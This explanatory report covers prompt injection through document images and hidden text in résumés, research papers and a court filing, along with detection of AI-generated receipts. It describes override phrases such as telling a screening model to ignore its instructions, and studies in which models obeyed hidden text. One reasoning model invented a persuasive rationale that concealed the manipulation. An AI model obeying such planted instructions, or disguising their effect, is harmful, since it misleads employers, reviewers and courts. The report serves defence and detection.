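Qwen's parameters are public, so Liu and colleagues could change its internal calculations. They measured the difference between Qwen's internal values for documents that contained an instruction and for harmless versions that merely described it, then added that difference while Qwen was processing the harmless version. Qwen sometimes carried out an instruction that the document did not contain. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect, nor did the same change at other places in the document. The method worked for all three aims, but its effect was weaker with images than with text.

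The researchers then prevented the rest of the model from using the part of the input that held the instruction. With text, this cut the success rate for adding a line from 91% to 0%. With images, the rate fell only from 53% to 47%, but the attack stopped when they blocked the entire page that contained the instruction.

The vision encoder seems to cause this difference, because it mixes information between patches and spreads the instruction into the embeddings for other parts of the page. When Liu and colleagues kept the instruction's own area blocked and replaced the embeddings for the rest of the page with those from a clean page, Qwen no longer followed the instruction.

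A company that wants to remove a suspicious sentence from a page should cover it in the image before the encoder processes it. Deleting the embeddings for that area afterwards would probably leave much of the instruction in place. The experiment used only one small model, and other encoders may spread information differently.

### Why the protection may not last

*Render Before Reading* attributes the gap between text and images to training. Developers teach models to follow instructions mainly with written examples, while images usually appear as material to describe or answer questions about. The paper compares four models before and after instruction training. For one, Qwen3.5-9B, the attack success rate rose from 2.4% to 69.0% with text, but only from 0% to 4.8% with images. The two versions of each model may differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that the training caused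 the gap.

A further experiment gives stronger support. The researchers trained three models on about 12,000 harmless instructions presented as images. Attacks through images then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often, although the training contained no attacks. Developers who train models to operate computers from screenshots could unintentionally weaken the protection in the same way. A company that relies on rendering should therefore repeat its tests whenever it changes models.

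Rendering also adds no protection when documents arrive as images. If the cleaning firm's customer receives a scanned invoice, any planted instruction is already in the picture, and the sender also controls the pixels. The customer can still benefit because its model obeys instructions in images less often than instructions in text.

How a company renders a document also affects whether the model receives a planted instruction. If the company uploads a PDF to a service that supplies both page images and extracted text, the model still receives the instruction as text. The software in *Render Before Reading* draws the text it receives in black on a white background, so if that text came from a PDF's text layer, the model would see words that the sender had hidden from human readers. An image of the page as a person sees it would omit those words.

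## Hidden text in job applications, papers and court filings

Job applicants, researchers and a few litigants have hidden words in the text layer of files that they expected software to read, usually by typing in white on a white background or in tiny letters. Most of these attempts target models that receive extracted text, so they have little to do with vision. A vision-language model is useful here mainly as a defence, because it can compare the extracted text with the visible page.

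### Nearly 200,000 résumés

The best evidence of how common the tactic is comes from recruitment. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs (July 2024 to November 2025). The other 113,405 came from several applicant tracking systems, which employers use to store and sort applications (July 2019 to December 2025).

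The researchers' software flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. The rate was 1.19% in the matching product and 0.91% in the tracking systems.

More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained data injection and no instructions. Most often, applicants had hidden a list of skills, but some had copied the requirements from the job advert or added a professional certificate. Instructions, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and recommend the applicant, appeared in 9.5% of the flagged résumés from the matching product and 4.3% of those from the tracking systems. The researchers found no computer-optimised attacks of the kind developed in laboratories, which often look like nonsense to people.

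Hiding text in résumés is an older tactic than screening by language models. Some résumés from 2019 already listed skills in hidden text, presumably because older software searched for keywords. An applicant who hides a list of skills today may be following old advice without thinking about language models.

According to the paper's abstract, the prevalence of these résumés has increased noticeably over the past one to two years, but the detailed results show a peak followed by a fall. In the tracking systems, the share was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and dropped to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, it fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. The estimated number of manipulated résumés in that product still grew, because the total number of résumés grew faster than the share fell. Zhang and colleagues suggest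 that publicity about prompt injection caused the peak and fear of being caught caused the fall, but they did not test either explanation.

HireEZ supplied the data, employs one of the authors and uses the resulting detectors in its products. It therefore stands to benefit if the problem looks serious and the detectors look effective. The researchers have published their code, but privacy rules and contracts prevent them from releasing the résumés, so outsiders cannot check the counts. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* lists five US National Science Foundation grants that also supported the work.

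### Comparing the page with the text layer

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors. The cheaper one checks a PDF for signs of text that a person could not see, such as type smaller than 4 points or a colour very close to the background. It then sends any suspicious passages to a language model (the researchers used GPT-5), which judges whether someone hid them on purpose.

The other detector compares each page's appearance with its text layer. Software turns each page into an image, extracts the text layer, and gives both to a vision-language model. The model checks for words in the extracted text that are missing from the images, then classifies the difference as deliberate or a harmless fault in the file.

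This comparison suits data injection because a hidden list of skills is not suspicious in itself. The names of three programming tools would be ordinary in a software engineer's résumé if they were visible, so they can be detected only by their absence from the visible page.

Detectors that read only the text did badly for this reason. The researchers mixed 100 manipulated résumés with 9,900 ordinary ones and tried three general detectors of prompt injection. PromptArmor found 7 of the 100 and PromptGuard found 5. DataSentinel found 87, but more than 99% of the résumés it flagged were ordinary, so it must have flagged nearly everything. The test could not show how the two new detectors compare, because it used only manipulated résumés that both had already caught.

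A text-only detector can do better if its developers train it for recruitment. *RAPIDS* (Augey, Levy and Akdemir, 2026) used a small language model to pick out suspicious résumés and a larger one to check them. Together, the models caught at least 98% of the attacks in two test collections, at about 3.5% of the cost of using GPT-5 mini alone. But the system looks for text that tries to override a screening tool's instructions, which a hidden list of skills does not do.

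### How far to trust the 1%

Zhang and colleagues checked their detectors by inspecting some of the résumés by hand. The table covers the 62,029 résumés from the matching product that both detectors could process.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Inspected | Confirmed as manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Cheaper detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Page comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
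| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From these results, the researchers estimate that 86.1% of the cheaper detector's flags were correct, compared with 92.7% for the page comparison. The cheaper detector's mistakes were mostly decorative text, fragments of watermarks, and unusual headers and footers. The page comparison sometimes flagged plainly visible text as hidden, especially in long documents.

The page comparison also missed more manipulated résumés. If the inspected samples were typical, it caught 77% of the roughly 724 that the two detectors found together, while the cheaper detector caught 94%. The page comparison took about 25 seconds and cost 1.3 US cents per résumé, compared with 1.4 seconds and about a hundredth of a cent for the cheaper detector. The researchers therefore used only the cheaper detector for their main results.

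The 1% is not quite the conservative lower bound they describe, because about one flag in seven was wrong, and removing those would bring the figure down to about 0.9%. The true share could also be much higher. Finding no hidden text in 100 unflagged résumés is consistent with a rate of up to about 3% among all the unflagged ones, which would mean more than 1,800 missed cases. The share of manipulated résumés in this group could then be as high as 4%.

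An employer could save money by running the page comparison only on résumés that the cheaper detector flags. In the study, that would have meant comparing 793 résumés for about $11 instead of all 62,029 for about $830. It would still have found the 517 résumés that both detectors flagged, and a sample of those contained no mistakes.

### What the comparison cannot catch

Comparing the page with the text layer reveals hidden text but not false claims. The check will miss an invented degree printed in ordinary type, because the page and the text agree. It will also miss an instruction to the model written in plain view, or altered pixels in a scanned certificate.

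The model that makes the comparison also has to read the hidden text, so an applicant could try to influence it, for example by adding a hidden sentence saying that the document has already passed its checks. The detector that measures text size and colour is harder to influence this way, but an applicant who knew its thresholds could choose type just large or dark enough to pass.

Finding hidden text in a résumé also does not prove that the applicant meant to cheat, because a template or file converter may have added it. Automatic rejection would punish some applicants for a software fault, and the EU AI Act imposes special duties on employers in hiring. It would be fairer to discard the hidden text, judge the visible résumé, and have a person review cases that seem deliberate. Giving the model only page images would also remove most hidden text, but the employer would not learn about attempts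 to deceive it.

### Whether hidden text gets people interviews

The hireEZ data contain no hiring decisions, so they do not show whether the tactic works. The evidence on that question comes from experiments with screening systems that researchers built themselves.

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, asked nine models to rate 150 pairs, each made up of a job advert and a professional profile from LinkedIn, as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They then added hidden text to the profiles. It contained relevant keywords, an invented job, an instruction to rate the candidate highly, or a false notice that the employer had relaxed its requirements. An attack counted as successful if the rating went up.

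The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded for some of the models. "High" and "minimal" refer to how much the model reasoned before it answered.

| Model | Keywords | Invented job | Instruction | Relaxed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.5 | 28.9 | 39.0 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.3 | 19.2 | 8.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.6 | 40.0 | 12.6 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5 mini, high | 9.1 | 16.6 | 20.6 | 38.1 |
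| GPT-5 mini, minimal | 93.7 | 97.1 | 92.3 | 95.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal | 82.4 | 99.6 | 82.6 | 99.5 |

Hidden keywords, which are closest to what most applicants in the hireEZ study used, were usually the least effective. Some of the cases where they worked may be chance, because a model can rate a borderline candidate differently from one run to the next. The false notice about requirements usually worked best, but Zhang and colleagues do not list it among the tactics they found in real résumés.

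With minimal reasoning, almost any added text seemed to raise the ratings that GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini gave. With more reasoning, GPT-5 mini resisted most attacks. An employer that turns reasoning down to save money on thousands of applications could make its system far easier to manipulate.

Hidden text also helped clearly unsuitable applicants. Three people with software hiring experience rated 61 pairs and unanimously rejected 19. The models rated 5.3% of those 19 as potential or strong matches without an attack, and 42.2% with one. The three raters disagreed on most of the 61 pairs, so the right rating is often unclear.

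The rates in a real system could be higher or lower. Mu and colleagues hid much of their text in web-page code, sometimes under labels such as "hidden skills". Text extracted from a PDF would normally contain only the words, so the hidden text might look more like a genuine part of the résumé. The models they tested are also no longer the newest.

As a defence, the researchers added a sentence telling the model to reject anyone who tried to cheat. The paper reports an average reduction in successful attacks of 10.1 percentage points, which seems to come from one small model, Qwen3 8B. On that model, the warning barely reduced the success rate of false notices about requirements, from 80.89% to 80.67%. It helped some other models much more, and cut the success rate on GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning by more than 60 points.

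The warning also made the model reject more honest applicants. The share of unaltered profiles it accepted fell from 46.2% to 33.7%, a drop of more than a quarter. Training the model to recognise instructions that did not belong in the profile reduced successful attacks by 15.4 percentage points and lowered acceptance of unaltered profiles to 35.9%. Using both defences reduced successful attacks by 26.3 points, but the model then accepted only 26.8% of honest applicants.

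### When other applicants do the same

A high rating does not get an applicant an interview if all the others have one too. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. They gave some of the résumés an extra sentence, which either called the applicant exceptionally well qualified or told the model to rate the applicant above everyone else.

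When the ten applicants were equally qualified and only one résumé contained the praise, that applicant rose by an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2, but only 0.6 with GPT-4o mini. The direct instruction raised the applicant by 4.1 and 2.4 places, respectively. The benefit shrank as more résumés contained the sentence, and almost disappeared when at least eight of the ten contained it. This is expected in a ranking, because one applicant can rise only if another falls.

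The researchers also tried a mixed group, in which five applicants had ten years of experience and the other five had five years. They conclude that the tactic is less effective on average when applicants differ in quality, which is true for three of the four combinations of model and sentence. But with DeepSeek and the direct instruction, a less experienced applicant rose by an average of 6.5 places, more than anyone gained in the equal group, partly because they started lower.

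If about 1% of real résumés contain hidden text, an applicant who uses it will often be the only one doing so for a given job, which is when the tactic works best. But this doesn't show that it works for most of the people in the hireEZ study, because Baxi and colleagues tested general praise and a command, not lists of skills, and used one job and two models.

A recruiter who reads only the model's explanation may not notice a problem. Wirth's *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (2026), a small case study, tested two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3 30B with hidden text instructing them to recommend a supermarket cashier for a data science job. The standard version invented technical experience, which a recruiter could check against the résumé. The reasoning version wrote that a native German speaker would fit in better at a company in Mannheim, an argument that is harder to refute because it starts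 from a fact. With more complicated instructions, the reasoning version revealed the manipulation by writing that it had "reframed" the applicant's basic skills. Wirth did not measure how often either version behaved like this.

### Hidden prompts in research papers

Some researchers now use language models to help them review papers submitted to journals and conferences. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that authors had hidden instructions for these models in papers on the preprint site arXiv. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers by searching for phrases like "GIVE A POSITIVE REVIEW". Some of the hidden instructions were only a short command, while others set out a detailed framework for the review.

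The search could find only papers that used those phrases and were publicly available. As Lin points out, authors could include the instruction in the version they send to reviewers and delete it before publication, so the count of 18 is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

According to The Decoder, most of the papers came from computer science departments at 14 universities in eight countries. A professor at KAIST in South Korea called the practice unacceptable and said one paper would be withdrawn. Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a response to reviewers who use AI.

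Waseda's defence is somewhat persuasive where reviewers are not supposed to use these models, because the hidden text affects only those who break the rule. But a command to write a positive review is a poor way to catch them, since the author benefits whenever it works. An instruction to include an odd phrase would expose the reviewer without changing the verdict. The organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, used this method in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that they were criticised for it on social media. Because hidden instructions can also be used to catch rule-breaking, a detector cannot treat every one as an attempt to cheat.

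The tactic has worked on AI reviewers in experiments. Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, ran 5,600 tests on papers published before November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. Instructions near the start of a paper had more influence than later ones. But in Mu and colleagues' tests on résumés, the end of the document was often among the most effective places, so a company should not assume that checking one part of a file is enough.

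The effect of hidden text on a model's verdict depends on the verdict the model would have given without it. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) reports acceptance rates of up to 100% with simple hidden prompts, but many of the models already accepted more than 95% of papers without them. The effect is clearer in *Invisible Text Injection*, an experiment on medical peer review in which acceptance rose from 0% to nearly 100%. The hidden text also made the models worse at finding scientific flaws.

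### A court filing in Connecticut

The same tactic has begun to appear in court filings. In July 2026, a man representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group filed a motion in the Connecticut Superior Court. The motion contained instructions in white 3-point type for any AI model that read it to agree with the motion and help reverse a clerk's earlier decision against him.

Judge Walter Spader found the hidden text without a detector when he noticed unusual white space while reviewing the documents on paper, according to *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026). The plaintiff hid more messages in later filings, including a joke and a link to a video, after the court ordered him to explain himself. He told the judge that the original instructions were an audit of whether the court used AI, and that the later messages were jokes.

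The judge did not believe the explanation. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the 6 August decision at length. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the text had no effect on any ruling, but the judge held that the attempt was wrong. He compared it to a private message to the court that the other side cannot see. Connecticut's new rule on AI in court did not cover the case because it deals with unreliable AI output, not tampering with the input. The judge relied instead on the court's general power to protect its proceedings and on the duty to file in good faith.

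Bush and Gray say the decision appears to be the first in the United States to punish such an attack on a court. A Brazilian labour court had already fined lawyers for a similar attempt, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*. The Connecticut plaintiff paid no fine and could continue his lawsuit, but he lost the right to file documents electronically.

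The instructions probably would not have worked on a good current model. For 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, journalists uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the case, and it ruled against the plaintiff. When they asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, it replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it. This was a single test. ChatGPT mentioned the hidden text only when asked, so a clerk who relied on its ruling would not have learned of the attempt.

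The plaintiff must now bring his documents to the clerk's office on paper. This has much the same effect as giving a model page images, because a printed page has no text layer and white type leaves no mark on it. He told 404 Media that the sanction would not stop someone from printing a message in light grey, which could still show up in the court's scan.

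## AI-generated receipts in expense claims

Giving a model only page images removes most hidden text but does not help against forged receipts, whose false information is visible on the page. Making a fake used to take some skill with an image editor, or a template from a website. A free AI tool can now produce an image of a restaurant bill on creased paper in under a minute. Schneier's *Faking Receipts with AI* quotes a Financial Times report of fakes that listed dishes matching real menus.

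### What AppZen counted

The most widely quoted figures come from AppZen, a US company whose software audits expense claims. In March 2025, none of the fake receipts it detected were AI-generated. In September 2025, about 14% were, according to *Expenses fraud* (2025) by ICAEW, the professional body for accountants in England and Wales, which cites the Financial Times. By mid-May 2026, the share was 70.8%. According to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026), that figure is based on 1,471 AI-generated receipts, totalling $148,143, from 745 employees at 174 companies.

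These are shares of the fakes that AppZen detected, not of all receipts. In Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, AppZen's chief technology officer, Kunal Verma, says that fakes remain "an extremely small percentage" of the receipts employees submit. If a company received 100,000 receipts and detected 100 fakes, 70.8% of those fakes would be about 71 receipts, or 0.07% of the total. The AI-generated share could also rise without any increase in fraud if people switched from templates to AI. The PYMNTS headline is wrong to call the figure 71% of expense fraud, because expense fraud also includes inflated mileage and genuine receipts for personal purchases.

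The speed of the change is uncertain too. The Star's *When it comes to spotting fake receipts, it’s AI vs AI* (2025), a New York Times article from September 2025, reports that AI chatbots produced about 30% of the fraudulent receipts AppZen was catching, roughly double the 14% for the same month. Neither article explains how AppZen counted. The 0% for March 2025 may also be too low, because AppZen only started building a tool to detect chatbot receipts after ChatGPT began producing realistic images.

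Other companies' figures vary even more. SAP Concur flagged about 1% of the receipts audited by one of its tools as potentially AI-generated, according to The Star. Expensify, another expense software company, detected hundreds a month among millions of receipts, or well under 0.1%. Their customers may behave differently, but SAP Concur's tool may also flag many genuine receipts, or Expensify's may miss many fakes.

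AI-generated receipts are usually for small sums. Business 2 Community's *AI-Generated Receipts Reshape Expense Fraud Controls* gives an average of about $100, compared with $182 for fakes made from templates. The median was only $32, so a few large claims must have raised the average. Verma says that employees choose low amounts to stay under the limits for automatic approval. That is plausible, but the amounts may also be low because lunches and taxi rides are cheap. Across the 174 companies, the detected claims came to about $850 per company.

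Small claims can add up when the same person keeps submitting them. One employee submitted 45 fake receipts averaging just under $50, and another submitted fakes totalling $12,900. AppZen reports a repeat offender rate of 41% at one of the ten largest US companies.

### What employees admit

Surveys suggest that far more people do this than AppZen catches. In May 2026, Emburse, which sells expense software, commissioned an online survey of 1,000 professional workers in the United States and 1,000 in the United Kingdom. Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI* (2026) reports that 40% of the Americans said they had used AI to generate a fake receipt for a business expense. That total includes 19% who had invented a purchase, 15% who had inflated the price of a real one, and 6% who had replaced a lost receipt for a genuine purchase. PYMNTS and Business 2 Community treat these three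 figures as shares of the people who admitted using AI, but they add up to 40%, so they must be shares of all the American respondents. Emburse's *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI* reports that 29% of the UK workers admitted to generating or manipulating receipts with AI.

If close to 40% of staff did this, AppZen's 174 corporate customers should have had far more than 745 offenders. AppZen must miss some fakes, but the survey probably also overstates the problem. Nearly one in ten respondents claimed to have built their own AI tool for faking receipts, which seems high for ordinary office workers and suggests that some answered carelessly or interpreted the question loosely.

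Perk's *1 in 5 employees regularly misrepresent expenses* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 8,000 business travellers in five countries, 40% had submitted an AI-generated receipt at least once and 8% did so regularly. Perk also sells expense software, so its agreement with the other surveys is weaker evidence than it would be from an independent source. All three companies benefit if employers worry about fake receipts, and each recommends the kind of product it sells. AppZen promotes its detectors, while Emburse and Perk also recommend company cards.

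### Photographs of damaged cars and goods

Insurers and retailers face a similar problem when customers send photographs as proof of damage, but no published figure is comparable to AppZen's. Aviva (2026) detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025. It says a growing number included AI-generated images, particularly in motor insurance, but not how many. The total was a record partly because it included Direct Line's claims, which Aviva counted after buying the company that year.

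Admiral's *The White Lie Effect* (2026) reports that the insurer detected £86.8 million in fraudulent claims in 2025, 71% more than the year before, and attributes part of the rise to better detection. Its examples include a designer watch that an AI filter had made look damaged, and a damaged car that appeared in two claims with different number plates. Other cases involved Photoshop or pictures copied from the internet, so AI was only one of several methods. Verisk's *AI editing tools are fueling a new era of insurance fraud* (2026) says that 98% of insurers blame AI editing tools for an increase in digital fraud, but that figure reflects insurers' opinions rather than a count of fraudulent claims.

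The most quoted source on refunds is Forter, which sells fraud prevention. Its chief executive said that refund claims with AI-altered images rose by more than 15% during 2025, according to Dataconomy's *Retailers struggle to spot AI doctored images in refund requests* (2025). Without knowing how many there were before, we cannot tell whether this is a large problem. Home of Direct Commerce's *80 per cent of retail fraud uses AI and returns abuse rising* describes a serious case in which a gang bought cheap items, generated pictures of them broken, and collected instant refunds while keeping the goods. Forter put the value of the fraud at $800,000.

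Individual retailers describe a much smaller problem. In Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (2026), the bag maker Bogg says it sees such pictures a couple of times a month. Boll & Branch, which sells bed linen, found a handful, one still carrying an AI watermark. Its chief executive acknowledged that others had probably got through.

### When the model reads a forgery correctly

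Suppose an employee asks an AI tool for a receipt for a €38 lunch that never happened. The employer's vision-language model extracts the restaurant's name, the date, the tax and the total exactly as they appear. Other software confirms that the sums add up, that the amount is below the meal limit, and that nobody has submitted the same receipt before. Every step works as designed, but the system approves the claim without checking whether the lunch took place.

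As with the cleaning firm's forged invoice, reading the receipt more accurately would not show that it is fake. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026) introduces a benchmark of about 10,000 receipts and other financial documents that tests how well models extract and interpret the printed content, but not whether they can tell if a receipt is genuine. Models can likewise read forged identity papers without verifying them.

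Some forgeries, mainly careless ones, contain contradictions or other flaws that a model can find. In *DocShield*, Zeng, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to look for visual flaws and logical errors. In one example, a baseball card lists a batting average of .381, but the numbers printed beside it work out to .281. AppZen says in *AI-generated fake receipts* that its software also checks the arithmetic on receipts and compares them with genuine ones from the same merchant.

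Patterns across several claims are harder to hide. An employee who always uses the same chatbot may submit bills from different restaurants with the same waiter's name or the same order of dishes. AppZen looks for such repetition in receipts that already seem suspicious, for example because the spending is unusual for the employee's job.

People are not a dependable alternative. ICAEW quotes its head of data analytics, Ian Pay, as saying that he has yet to see an AI-generated receipt that would fool him, but he would not know about any that had. He advises reviewers to be suspicious of receipts that look too perfect. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people wrongly judged real receipts and lists to be synthetic in 51.3% of cases. They often cited creases, warped paper or uneven text, all of which are normal in a photograph of a receipt.

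Gaweda, van Es and colleagues (2025) found in *Accidents that never happened* that experienced professionals judged AI-manipulated photographs of car damage correctly only about half the time, no better than guessing.

### Why detectors do worse on documents

Detection software can look for traces that image generators leave in the pixels. Researchers have developed most of these detectors on photographs of people, objects and scenes, so it was unclear how well they would work on receipts. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) compared receipts with such photographs under matched conditions.

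Researchers collected 545 photographs of documents, including receipts, tickets and books, and 545 ordinary photographs. They then used the same image generators, with the same settings, to make synthetic versions of both. All the originals came from cameras, so a difference between photographs and scans could not explain the results.

The researchers also adjusted each detector so that it passed 95% of real images. Otherwise, a detector could score higher just by flagging more images, real or fake. The table shows the percentage of fakes each detector found.

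| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| DDA | 72.66 | 59.41 |
| B-Free | 65.30 | 51.49 |
| MIRROR | 56.18 | 49.37 |
| OmniAID | 38.00 | 29.45 |
| DRCT | 14.37 | 18.96 |
| Effort | 2.90 | 5.30 |

The four better detectors all found fewer fakes among documents. DRCT and Effort found slightly more, but they missed most fakes of either kind. AUC, which measures how often a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real image, does not depend on the threshold. It was lower on documents for all six detectors, by about seven percentage points on average.

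Even the best of these results would be hard to use in an expense system, because passing 95% of real images means flagging one genuine receipt in 20.

One reason for the gap is that the traces in documents are concentrated in smaller areas. Many detectors examine only a square from the middle of the image, which on a receipt may be mostly blank paper, so they often miss the most revealing part of a fake document. Fu and colleagues divided images into a grid of 25 overlapping or neighbouring squares and compared the highest score with the score for the middle. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.241 for ordinary photographs and 0.327 for documents.

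Areas with more text usually contain better evidence of AI generation, probably because generators leave traces around the sharp edges of letters. The detector DDA found 44.57% of fakes from areas without text and 63.07% from areas with a lot of text. B-Free's rate rose from 42.67% to 58.53%, but OmniAID's did not improve.

An earlier benchmark, TextFake, had found the opposite, that detectors did worse as text increased. Fu and colleagues attribute this to a fixed threshold. For B-Free, the threshold that let 95% of real images pass was 0.779 in areas without text but only 0.214 in areas with dense text. A detector that flags everything above 0.5 would therefore miss many fakes in dense text, even though it separates them from real documents better there. An employer should set the threshold using its own genuine receipts instead of accepting the supplier's default.

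### Newer generators and digital receipts

Fu and colleagues also built a larger collection, AIGDoc, with 27,000 synthetic images. Some were entirely AI-generated, while in others an AI editor changed only an important detail, such as an amount or a date. Each test used equal numbers of real and synthetic images, so guessing would be right half the time. The best of nine existing detectors, PROBE, averaged 70.2% accuracy.

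The researchers then trained their own detector. It averaged 69.5% when it examined the middle of each image and 79.1% when it examined the area with the most text. Training it on documents instead of ordinary photographs raised the average to 85.3%.

Accuracy differed widely between generators. The final version was right on 83.9% of documents from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, but on only about 60% of those from Google's Nano Banana 2. An employee can choose whichever generator best evades detection, so the weakest result matters more than the average.

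Digital documents, which have never been on paper, were even harder. When Nano Banana 2 edited these, the new detector was right exactly half the time. With another editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, DDA's accuracy fell from 78.9% on photographed documents to 23.9% on digital ones. Airlines, hotels and taxi apps often email receipts, so a detector that works only on photographs of paper would not cover a large part of business travel.

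General vision-language models may be somewhat better at checking receipts than other documents. *TextRich* (2026) tested whether Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B could distinguish real pictures containing text from those made by GPT-Image-2. The model did best on receipts out of six categories, but it recognised only 6.9% of the fake tables. The best specialised detector in the study was more accurate overall.

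### Commercial services, general models and free tools

An employer that wants to buy or build a detector has three main options: a commercial service, a general vision-language model such as Gemini, or a free specialised tool. In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial services, seven general models and 24 free tools on the same 100 images in July 2026.

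Of the 100 images, 79 were fake and 21 were real, so a program that always answered "fake" would be right 79% of the time. In an expense system where one receipt in a thousand was fake, the same program would be right 0.1% of the time. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the images were fake.

The researchers ranked the tools by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes account of both kinds of error:

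MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of fakes caught, TN the number of real images passed, FP the number of real images wrongly flagged, and FN the number of fakes missed. A perfect tool scores 1, and one that always gives the same answer scores 0. The table shows selected results, with the first three columns of figures in per cent.

| Tool | Type | Fakes caught | Real images passed | Accuracy | MCC |
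|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 98.7 | 85.7 | 96.0 | 0.876 |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 83.5 | 90.5 | 85.0 | 0.646 |
| Hive | Commercial | 30.4 | 100.0 | 45.0 | 0.290 |
| Gemini | General model | 51.9 | 95.2 | 61.0 | 0.389 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General model | 35.4 | 100.0 | 49.0 | 0.322 |
| GLM-5.2 | General model | 89.9 | 0.0 | 71.0 | −0.152 |
| ntire2026_deepfake | Free tool | 54.4 | 81.0 | 60.0 | 0.289 |
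| dima806_ai_vs_real | Free tool | 100.0 | 9.5 | 81.0 | 0.277 |
| Always "fake" | Comparison | 100.0 | 0.0 | 79.0 | 0 |

Two of the five commercial services clearly outperformed the general models, but the other three did no better than the best of those models. GLM-5.2 had higher accuracy than Gemini or Claude, although it labelled every real image as fake. Claude labelled no real images as fake but missed almost two-thirds of the fakes.

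Hive's low detection rate seems to be largely due to its threshold. Its AUC was 0.90, so it usually scored fakes higher than real images, but most fakes still scored below the 0.5 cut-off. As with text-heavy documents, a different threshold could make the detector much more useful.

The results are weak evidence about receipts, because none of the categories consisted of documents. The fakes were mainly face swaps, video stills, avatars and edited photographs, and the real images were selfies, portraits and everyday scenes. Of the 100 images, 78 were also very small, at no more than 256 pixels on their longer side. The false alarm rates are imprecise too, because only 21 images were real. Claude raised no false alarms on those 21, which is consistent with a true false alarm rate of up to about 13%.

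### Provenance marks

A detector can look for a mark that the image generator added on purpose, rather than for accidental traces. Deshmukh and colleagues describe two such systems. Content Credentials, a standard from the industry coalition C2PA, attaches signed information about an image's origin to the file. Google's SynthID hides a signal in the image itself.

A valid mark from an image generator is strong evidence that the receipt is not an original. It does not prove that the expense was false, because some employees use AI to replace a receipt they have lost. They should have told their employer, but a human reviewer needs to ask the employee what happened before treating the case as theft.

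A missing mark is weak evidence that a receipt is real. Some generators don't add one, and metadata is lost when someone screenshots or photographs the image. A signal in the pixels should be more likely to survive, because the new image captures it with the rest of the picture.

Cameras can also sign the photographs they take, which would help show that a picture had not been changed since. If an employee printed a fake receipt and photographed it with such a camera, the signature would still be valid, because the photograph itself would be genuine.

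### Checking the purchase instead of the picture

An employer can avoid much of this uncertainty by checking whether the purchase took place. If the employee paid for the €38 lunch with a company card, the card record should show a payment of that amount to that restaurant on the right day. An invented meal has no matching payment, and an inflated bill differs from the amount charged. The check works equally well whether the receipt was faked with a template, AI or some future tool.

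In the AIGDoc results, detectors found many generated documents, which contradicts PYMNTS's claim that AI-generated receipts contain nothing to detect. The results still support matching receipts to card records, which PYMNTS calls the only defence left, because a payment record does not become less reliable when a new image generator appears.

However, an employer may have no independent record when employees pay with cash or a personal card. In Perk's survey, 66% of employees had no company card or worked where only some staff could get one. The employer could ask for a bank statement, but an employee can forge that too, and honest staff may not want to reveal their other purchases.

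A card record usually also shows only the total, not the items. An employee could buy a present at a department store and submit a generated receipt that lists office supplies for the same amount. The merchant, date and total would match the card record. To catch this, the employer needs the itemised receipt from the merchant. ICAEW reports that many companies are testing systems in which merchants send receipts to them directly. This gives the employee no chance to alter the file, but it works only with merchants that take part.

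If neither source is available, an employer can compare the claim with the employee's diary, travel bookings and past expenses. AppZen once found a batch of AI-generated receipts for flights and hotels in Bangkok, a city the employee had not visited. Travel records could expose an invented trip like this, but they would not show whether an employee who did go to Bangkok paid for a particular taxi.

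The median claim is $32, so a detailed investigation of every doubtful receipt would often cost more than the fraud. Software can match claims to card payments at little cost, so staff can concentrate on unmatched claims and on people who submit many of them. Employers should also check a random sample of claims below the automatic approval limit, because otherwise an employee who learns the limit can keep submitting false claims under it.

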